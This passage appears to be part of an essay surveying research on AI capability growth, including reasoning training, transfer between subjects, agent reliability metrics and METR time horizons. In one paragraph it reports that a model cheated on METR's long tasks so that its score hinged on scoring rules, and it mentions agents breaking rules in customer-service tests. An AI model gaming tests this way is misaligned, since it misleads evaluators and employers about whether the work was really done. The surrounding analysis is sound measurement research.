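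Reasoning models have a third input, the time they spend working through a problem. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models, including reasoning models. Its method, ADeLe, first rates how much of each ability a question demands. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, from 0 (none of the ability) to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model's score on a scale is the level at which it gets about half the questions right, leaving out questions that demand more of some other ability.

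Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models that reason at length did better on logic, quantitative reasoning, abstraction, finding relevant information and, more surprisingly, understanding other people. Across all the questions, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters got 69.8% right, slightly more than a Llama model with 405 billion parameters that didn't reason at length (68.3%). Adding parameters also helped less as models grew. Among the Llama models, going from 11 billion to 90 billion parameters added 18 percentage points, and going from 90 billion to 405 billion added only four.

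However, Zhou and colleagues compared finished models, and the 14-billion-parameter model came from a different family and had different training data, so thinking time may not explain all of its advantage. The result on understanding other people is based on only about 300 questions.

The 18 scales may measure fewer than 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right. Given one question the model had got right and one it had got wrong, the program could tell which was which 84% of the time using all the ratings, and 81% using only six. The ADeLe Team still prefer scales chosen in advance to factor analysis, which can't find an ability that every model in the sample has to the same degree.

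*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* plots the scores of 21 models by release date. The best scores rose in all ten groups of abilities, nearly always in a straight line, although the data leave out Claude models and any work that isn't text. If knowledge depends mostly on size and logic mostly on reasoning, developers must have been increasing both inputs, as in the earlier invented example where one budget paid for every input.

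### What reinforcement learning costs

Models learn to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning, which gets little information from each unit of compute. In pretraining, a model can learn from every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get one score for the whole attempt. An attempt at a week's worth of software work could take hours of computing and produce only one score.

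OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. Letting the finished model think 100 times longer raised its accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from roughly a third to two thirds. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 percentage points for thinking and 16 for reinforcement learning. At that rate, reinforcement learning would have to grow several thousandfold to match the 60-point gain from longer thinking. However, longer thinking makes every use of the model more expensive, while the developer pays for training only once.

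Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total compute at first because developers used so little of it. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. If reinforcement learning already uses 100 units, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. In July 2025, xAI published a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

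Progress has not slowed since then. METR's time horizons rose from about two hours for GPT-5 to about a working week in late 2026. Developers may have found more efficient methods, spent much more on training, or let models think for longer, and the time horizons don't show how much each contributed.

The work required also varies between subjects, because someone has to prepare problems with answers that a computer can check. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected problems in six subjects and removed those that were duplicated, faulty or too easy. They kept about a third of the mathematics problems but fewer than 2% of 232,000 science questions. They filtered science more strictly partly because its data and automatic checker were less accurate.

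### How far training in one subject helps with others

Developers would not have to prepare problems for every subject if training in one improved a model's performance in the rest. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training copies of an open model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce worked solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four benchmarks of each kind.

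| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics. But supervised fine-tuning made the model much worse at tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, while reinforcement learning made it somewhat better at them. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference when they examined more than 20 existing models.

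Most of the gain in other reasoning comes from one of the four benchmarks, which tests planning. Scores on it rose from 10.7 to 68.6 with supervised fine-tuning and to 65.4 with reinforcement learning. The average of the other three rose only from 36.6 to 37.5 with supervised fine-tuning, and to 46.2 with reinforcement learning.

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less. Reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to copy another model's writing. This explanation fits their measurements of the models' outputs, but it fits their measurements of the models' internal workings less well, because the two methods changed these by almost the same amount on tasks that need little reasoning.

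Research from 2026 suggests that supervised fine-tuning can transfer better than this. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that performance in other subjects first fell and then recovered as training continued, so a short experiment can miss the gain. Good worked solutions and a more capable starting model also helped, although the models' safety got worse as their reasoning improved. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that larger datasets transfer better because they include more of the rare ways to solve a problem. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that poor transfer may come more from unfavourable training conditions than from the method. Variety in the training data therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of method.

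Whether an ability needs its own training data also depends on the subject. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when trained on other subjects. They improved at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables mainly when trained on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned a lot of mathematics, coding and science in pretraining, and that almost any training in reasoning helped them use it.

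Three models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored at most 1 out of 100 on zebra puzzles, in which a solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A model of the same size that Cheng and colleagues trained on six subjects, including zebra puzzles, scored 39. It also solved puzzles that the model it started from couldn't solve even with many attempts. But on the AIME, a mathematics competition, the smaller starting model caught up with its trained version when both had 64 attempts at each problem. Training seems to have taught the model something new about zebra puzzles, but in mathematics it mostly made existing ability easier to use.

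Transfer was also weaker on harder tasks. Practice in other subjects helped with simple programming exercises much more than with contest programming. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its AIME score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on simple programming fell from 82.3 to 73.1. Training on harder problems in one subject can therefore reduce a model's ability in another.

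A model trained on all six subjects together did about as well in each as a model trained only on that subject, and sometimes better, so the subjects didn't interfere with one another. But this result doesn't show that combined training needs less data, because the model still had 3,000 problems from every subject, or 18,000 in all.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes small models that learned to pick the best of several proposed answers. Training on mathematics helped them pick better programs, but training on programs did little for mathematics. One likely reason is that a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests, so the model sometimes learns from a wrong score. Two subjects can both be easy to check but differ in how much training on them helps with other work.

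### From work that is easy to check to work that isn't

Wei's argument about verification is most worrying for work that no computer can grade. Developers already train models on some of this work with a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's preferences to score whole responses. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the practice tasks from that of the scoring. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on either 5,000 mathematics problems or 5,000 conversational requests, and scored the attempts with either an answer key or a reward model.

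| Practice | Scoring | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training the model on conversation, without an answer key, improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did. Either kind of training raised its coding score by about 24 points. Transfer from mathematics to conversation was weaker, since training on mathematics with an answer key raised the conversation score by 26 points, compared with 57 points from training on conversation.

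More practice on checkable questions did not close this gap. Yin and colleagues compared their models with General-Reasoner, a model of the same size that had practised on about 230,000 checkable questions from many fields. It scored 30.3 on conversation, almost the same as the model that had practised on 5,000 mathematics problems. Longer answers don't seem to explain the gap, since it remained on another test that corrects for length and formatting.

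This supports both Amodei's claim that training on verifiable tasks improves other work and his doubt about how far that improvement extends. Conversation is a fairly easy case because people can say which of two replies they prefer in a minute or so, and enough of these judgments can train a reward model. They can't judge two plans for a mission to Mars that quickly, so a reward model for such plans would be much harder to build. Yin and colleagues also used an AI model to judge the conversations, so the scores may partly reflect that model's biases.

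### Training environments for separate industries

Developers buy training environments to give models practice in particular kinds of work. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an accounting program, with tasks for a model to attempt and a way to score the results. Burnham took heavy spending on these environments as a sign that abilities don't all rise together.

Even when skill transfers well from other tasks, a developer buys a training environment if the extra improvement is worth more than the environment costs. Suppose practice in other work has already raised a model's score on accounting tasks from 20% to 70%, and an accounting environment would raise it to 75%. If the environment costs $10 million and customers would pay $50 million for the extra five points, the developer should buy it, even though transfer would have supplied 50 of the 55 points gained.

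A simple model shows why the number of industries is also a poor guide. Suppose a developer wants to raise a model's ability in n industries by one unit each. One unit of practice in an industry raises ability there by one unit and in every other industry by τ, a number between 0 and 1. If the developer spreads practice evenly, the total it needs is

total practice = n / (1 + (n − 1)τ)

With 100 industries and no transfer, the developer needs 100 units of practice. If transfer (τ) is 0.1, it needs about 9, and the total never exceeds 10 however many industries it adds. But in both cases it buys environments for all 100 industries. The cases differ in the amount of practice per industry, which developers rarely publish.

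The formula assumes that transfer continues at a constant rate as practice grows. Yin and colleagues' comparison with General-Reasoner suggests transfer can level off. If it does, each new kind of work needs some practice of its own, and the total practice needed keeps rising with the number of industries.

The purchases also fit Amodei's explanation that developers buy many environments to get enough variety for skills to transfer. A better test would be to train a model on environments from nine industries and measure its ability in a tenth. If the model needed less practice in each new industry than in the last, transfer would be strong. Developers could run this test privately, but most published evidence comes from experiments like Cheng and colleagues' study of six subjects.

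We might learn more from prices than from purchases. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that forecasts for tasks AI can't yet do should start from factors such as how much data exists for a task and how expensive it is to score attempts. If an environment for laboratory work cost 100 times as much as one for coding and improved the model by the same amount, AI would probably progress more slowly at laboratory work, even if both abilities responded to training in the same way.

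### Small open models and the frontier

In these experiments, a developer could get the first gains in many subjects from one set of inputs. Yin and colleagues found that most of the improvement in mathematics and coding came with only 1,000 practice requests. The developer needed separate inputs for harder problems, for kinds of task that were rare in pretraining, and for much of the quality of conversation. Even then, it could often use the same chips and training methods for each, so mostly the practice material and the scoring had to be different.

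This may not apply to the largest models. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) studied 63 models and found that better reasoning went with worse truthfulness in small ones, while the two rose together in larger ones. The change came at about 3.5 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 13.4 billion. Yin and colleagues' main model and the smaller of Cheng and colleagues' two both fall within that range, so a slightly larger model might have shown a different relationship between abilities. The leading models also use far more training compute than any in the pretraining experiments. Erdil estimates that they passed 10^24 operations around 2023, more than 300 times the largest budget that Roberts and colleagues used.

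Another problem is that the main transfer experiments all use Qwen models. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. The effect was often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be specific to how Qwen's developer trained its models.

Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns of transfer in their 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, which is some reason to expect the patterns to hold in larger ones. But two effects could change them at the frontier, in opposite directions. Larger models have learned about more subjects in pretraining, so if familiarity makes transfer possible, more subjects should behave as mathematics and coding did in the small models. Leading models, though, have probably already made the easy gains, leaving the difficult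 work where transfer was weakest.

METR's November 2026 results differed sharply between software tasks and open-ended research, which suggests that the second effect still matters. By then, leading models had received a vast amount of training in reasoning, but it had not made them good at designing new AI evaluations.

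## Whether reliability rises with capability

Even on software tasks, where training in reasoning has helped most, a model that can do a task doesn't always succeed at it. This gap could persist however good models become at reasoning if reliability is a separate capability. But if reliability is the same ability measured against a stricter standard, it should improve as models do, though with a delay.

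### Running the same task five times

The most detailed evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a Princeton University team that includes Narayanan. The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

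Their twelve metrics cover four qualities that engineers look for in aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems whose failures can kill people.

| Quality | What the metrics measure | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, use the same kinds of action, follow the same order and cost the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request | Most models cope well with the first two; many still stumble on rewording |
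| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two | The match improved; telling successes from failures improved on τ-bench only |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that could do | Fewer violations, and few severe ones |

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the requests with typos and abbreviations, renamed data fields, or caused faults such as timeouts in about a fifth of the agent's tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then used GPT-4o to check the records for broken rules, such as a refund for the wrong amount.

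The metric for consistent results is

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs in which the agent succeeded. A task that the agent always solves, or never solves, counts as 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 60%. One solves the same 60% of tasks every time, so its C is 1. The other solves every task on three attempts out of five, so its C is 0.04. (Five runs are few enough for luck to matter. An agent that succeeded or failed by coin flip would average 0.2.)

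Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers left safety out because a rare disaster would hardly change the average.

Even this small gain may come partly from higher accuracy. The overall score includes a measure of predictability, which is one minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result. An agent that always states its true average success rate scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, although in both cases its confidence gives no indication of which tasks it will fail.

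Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. Their two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and they tested only one set of supporting software on each. The choice of metrics is partly a matter of judgment, and the AI judge makes mistakes. Where a model allowed it, they turned off random variation in its word choice. Developers often leave some variation on to get better answers, so agents in actual use may be less consistent than the ones tested.

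### Why consistency can stay flat

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, and sometimes more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. A simpler possible explanation is that the consistency formula gives full marks for failing a task every time, so a weak model can score well by never solving the hard tasks.

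The same arithmetic could explain the flat trend even if a single ability determines success. With five tasks in order of difficulty, an older model might always solve the first, solve the second half the time, and never solve the rest. Its accuracy would be 30% and its long-run consistency 0.8. A newer model might always solve the first three, solve the fourth half the time, and never solve the fifth. Its accuracy would be 70%, but its consistency would still be 0.8, because each model has one task that it solves only some of the time. A customer who needs only the second task would still see the success rate rise from 50% to 100%.

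In the Princeton results for GAIA, consistency tended to rise or fall steadily as tasks got harder. This could still fit the idea that models are inconsistent near the limit of their ability, though we might then expect consistency to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. GAIA has only three levels of difficulty, so a strong model might be inconsistent only on the hardest level and a weak one only on the easiest, which would produce both patterns.

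This explanation works less well for the other weaknesses. A model that can book a flight from a neatly written request should also be able to book it when the customer writes "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning", since the task is no harder. Models differed a lot in how well they handled such changes, and the newest ones were only modestly better. Oddly, agents also handled real technical faults well but rewording poorly.

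The explanation also doesn't account for how poorly agents predict their own failures. If an agent reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, its confidence matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. On GAIA, newer models' confidence scores were no better at separating successes from failures, and those of some of the newest models were worse.

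Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that enough capability would make reliability redundant. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim certainty every time. But current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep introducing harder ones. Two imperfect models can be equally accurate but differ in consistency, and developers can more easily find and fix the cause of a failure that happens every time.

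That is a good reason to measure reliability, but it doesn't show that reliability needs its own inputs. The uneven improvement is better evidence. Confidence came to match success rates more closely, especially in Claude models, and rule-breaking fell, while consistency hardly changed. The researchers suspect that developers deliberately trained for the first two, but can't confirm it because companies keep their training methods private. If they are right, parts of reliability improve when developers work on them and stay much the same when they don't, as capabilities do in Burnham's contingent world.

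### How errors compound

Small differences in reliability mattered in the earlier ten-step chain, and they matter more as tasks get longer. If each of n steps succeeds with probability s, the chance of finishing is sⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is hard to notice in a short demonstration, but it means a 100-step job usually succeeds instead of usually failing. Longer time horizons therefore partly reflect greater reliability. Models may not be making fewer mistakes, though, because an agent that notices and corrects a mistake can still finish the task.

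The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a model of METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Success then declines with task length as a radioactive substance decays:

S(t) = (½)^(t/h)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a horizon of one hour succeeds at 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. To find the 80% horizon, set S(t) to 0.8:

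t = h × log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32h

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. The predicted 80% horizon would be about a third of that, or 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27 minutes. Other models also fell short of a third in Kwa and colleagues' original measurements, where the 80% horizon was a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizon.

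Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out. One way to write it is

S(t) = (½)^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is above 1, the risk of failure grows as the task goes on, as it does for an ageing car part. If k is below 1, the risk falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and most were close to 0.6. These results persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant failure rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* also reports an estimate of k for people, about 0.37.

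The table shows what these values imply for tasks shorter and longer than the 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

AI agents are therefore worse at short tasks than Ord's first model predicted and better at long ones. Differences between tasks may be part of the reason, since GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. An agent that is still on course after an hour is probably working on a task that suits it. If task differences do matter in this way, much of the decline in success on longer tasks comes from abilities the agent lacks, and less of it comes from random slips than the step-by-step arithmetic suggests.

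### The 50% and 80% horizons since GPT-4

With k at 0.6, the 50% horizon is about 6.6 times the 80% horizon. Most of METR's later measurements are close to that ratio. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and then corrected a statistical mistake. The table gives the resulting estimates for some of those models and for newer ones on the same tasks, up to spring 2026.

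| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 6–7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 32 minutes | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 3.9 |
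| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 hours 42 minutes | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Probably at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | At least 5 |

The revision raised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon by 11% and its 80% horizon by more than half, from 27 to 42 minutes. Opus 4.5 is now ahead of GPT-5 at both levels, whereas the old figures showed it well ahead at 50% but only level at 80%. The apparent lack of progress at 80% therefore came largely from the measurement.

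From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew about 300-fold and the 50% horizon grew by a similar factor, at least 240-fold. Even Marcus, who considers reliability the main problem with this kind of AI, says the 80% curve has the same general shape at a much lower level.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most interesting exception. Its 50% horizon is half that of Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon is longer. GPT-5.4 has almost the same 50% horizon as Gemini, but its 80% horizon is 40% shorter. If these differences are real, companies can improve the 80% horizon separately from the 50% horizon.

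These differences may not be real, because the estimates are noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take. If the true figure were near the bottom of the range, the 50% horizon would be less than five times the 80% horizon, and Opus 4.6 would look much like Gemini.

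For some newer models, the estimate depends more on the scoring rules than on chance. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts in which it cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. An employer would probably count them as failures, since a program that passes its tests by a trick may not do what the employer wanted. By that standard, a model that gets very high scores can be much less reliable at the work itself.

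### A separate dimension or a stricter standard

METR's figures mostly support the view that reliability is the same ability at a stricter standard, and so does Hamilton's analysis. As models improved, k hardly changed, and nearly all the progress came from a lower risk of failure at every point in a task. If k stays the same, whatever doubles the 50% horizon also doubles the 80% and 99% horizons.

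On this view, a stricter standard only delays the same progress. A factor of 6.6 is about 2.7 doublings, so at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach a given task length at 80% success about ten months after they reached it at 50%.

Much useful work needs a success rate of at least 99%, but the delay for 99% success is far harder to estimate. If a model's 50% horizon is five hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a k of 0.6 implies about 16 seconds. The corresponding delays are a little under two years and about three years. Ord adds that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The data are not enough to tell which curve is right for such short tasks.

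METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If 2% of tasks had wrong answer keys, even a perfect model would score only 98%. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the horizons it does publish, but that is an extrapolation.

The trend may also not hold outside such tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the length of tasks AI could do with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results had predicted.

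A time horizon also doesn't measure whether an agent can tell which of its attempts failed. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds and gets 900 right. If it can't tell which ones are wrong, a company that checks 200 refunds at random will catch about 20 of the 100 mistakes. If the agent gives its mistakes the lowest confidence, the company can check the 200 refunds with the lowest confidence and catch all 100. The agent is 90% accurate in both cases, but the company can safely leave most of the work to it only in the second.

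The Princeton results suggest that this kind of predictability doesn't reliably improve with accuracy, at least on open-ended tasks like GAIA's. Predictability matters less when a person reviews everything, which helps explain why programmers adopted AI assistants long before those assistants were dependable. For an agent that works alone, poor predictability could be the bottleneck even after its average success rate is high. Developers could fix this by teaching agents to recognise when they are likely to fail, or by making failures so rare that nobody needs to find them.

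## Whether ability spreads from strong areas to the rest

An agent that knew when to ask for help with software could still be poor at most other work. Developers have concentrated on coding and mathematics, and the time horizons discussed so far were measured almost entirely on tasks from software and related fields. These measurements show how far the best abilities have advanced, but not whether the range of tasks AI can do has grown as quickly.

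A test of one model on one day can't show whether a weak area is improving as fast as the strong ones from a lower start or hardly improving at all. Suppose a model's time horizon in software is 100 minutes and doubles every four months, reaching 6,400 minutes, or about 107 hours, after two years. Its horizon in another kind of work starts at two minutes.

| Doubling time in the weaker area | Horizon after two years | Compared with software |
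|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 137 hours | Longer |
| 4 months | 2 hours 8 minutes | 50 times shorter |
| 20 months | 5 minutes | About 1,400 times shorter |
| No improvement | 2 minutes | 3,200 times shorter |

When both areas double at the same rate, the weaker one trails by a fixed number of months:

lag = d × log₂ R

Here d is the doubling time and R is how many times shorter the weaker area's horizon is. With d at four months and R at 50, the lag is about 23 months. Users would always find such a model jagged, and the gap in hours would keep growing, but every ability would keep improving. In the bottom two rows, the weaker area increasingly limits any job that needs both areas.

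### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and, by a separate method, from data on Tesla's self-driving software. Many developers publish only a model's overall score on a benchmark. METR then had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and looked for the horizon h that best fits

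score = average over all tasks of σ(0.6 × log₂(h / t))

where t is the time each task takes a person and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. With a slope of 0.6, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

Epoch AI reports that people succeed at about 73% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best systems at the time of its comparison solved a little over 40%. METR divides the human time by the human success rate, because a task that people often fail is harder than its length suggests. For OSWorld, this gives about two and a half minutes. If every task took that long, a system that solved 40% of them would have a time horizon of a little over a minute and a half.

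| Kind of work | 50% horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, software | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer or website | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |

METR found no kind of work in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use was about two years behind software work but improving at a similar rate, which is the best evidence here that lagging areas started late rather than stopped improving.

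Self-driving improved much more slowly, at a rate that would increase performance eightfold in five years. A horizon that doubled every four months would grow more than 30,000-fold in that time. But Tesla trains its driving software separately, so its slow progress doesn't show what happens to the weaker abilities of a general model.

A narrow weakness may explain part of the gap in computer use. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If clicking were the only problem, a model that learned to click accurately could suddenly complete many more tasks. But models also did poorly on WebArena, a test of website tasks that gave them the page's underlying contents instead of a picture, so inaccurate clicking can't explain the whole gap.

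Time horizons also don't suit every kind of work. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. But a question about a long video may take no more steps to answer than one about a short video, so this doesn't mean the model can do 1,000 minutes of work.

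The same number of doublings in time horizon can also represent very different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks without assuming that each doubling in task length adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

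In 2025, the horizon for computer use was near the bottom of that range. If computer-use tasks follow the same pattern, the horizon could grow more than tenfold with little improvement in ability. A doubling time similar to those in other areas would then exaggerate how well computer use was keeping up. Fithian studied only METR's tasks, so the pattern may differ for other work.

METR says its data can't show whether other weak areas will catch up or stagnate, because computer use was the only area in its data with such short time horizons. The benchmarks also leave out most of the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

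### A single number for jaggedness

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a way to measure unevenness directly. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, first compare a model's score on each task with people's scores:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. Any z above 3 counts as 3, and any below −3 as −3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across all the tasks:

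J = √(average of (z − average z)²)

A model that is better than people by the same amount at everything has a J of 0, and so does a model that is worse by the same amount at everything. The index therefore measures how even a model's abilities are, regardless of their overall level.

The paper works through an example with two tasks. One is the AIME mathematics contest, on which humans average 6.24 out of 15. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

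| Model | AIME score | AIME z | ARC-AGI-1 score | ARC-AGI-1 z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved far more at the puzzles than at mathematics, as we'd expect if a weak ability were catching up.

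But mathematics scores had little room to improve. A perfect AIME score would have raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's z by only 0.51, to 2.50, whereas a perfect score on the puzzles would have raised its z there by 2.59. So J could have fallen even if the new model's mathematical ability had advanced as much as its visual reasoning.

The choice of tasks matters even more. If we add an imaginary third task on which both models are two standard deviations below people, J rises slightly, from 1.70 to 1.76, so the same two models have become more jagged instead of less. Morris and colleagues use the example to illustrate the method and leave measuring real models to later research.

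A longer list of tasks would help, but researchers would have to agree on one. Theories of human cognition list about ten to twenty broad abilities, while the European Commission's catalogue of professional skills has about 14,000 entries. The limit of 3 also becomes a problem as models improve, because a model that was 3 standard deviations above people at one task and 10 above them at another would have a J of 0 despite that gap.

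The index could be more useful for comparing versions of one model during training. Morris and colleagues suggest that more varied pretraining data might make a model less jagged, and that reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks might make it more jagged. A developer could test this by measuring J on the same long list of tasks before and after each training stage.

### Tidy tests and messy work

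Work can also be hard for AI because it is messy, even in a field where AI is strong. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are so unrealistic that its results say almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. Part of the argument uses differences that METR's researchers had listed themselves:

- A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for judgment about what a good result is.
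- No task involves working or competing with other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake severely.

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people working on real projects may not know at first what needs doing, their goals can change along the way, and they may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well. METR (2026) noted in January that most human tasks lasting months require collaboration, but that none of its own tasks involve interacting with a person throughout. An employer therefore couldn't tell from a three-year horizon whether the AI could work alone for three years or only with a manager's regular feedback.

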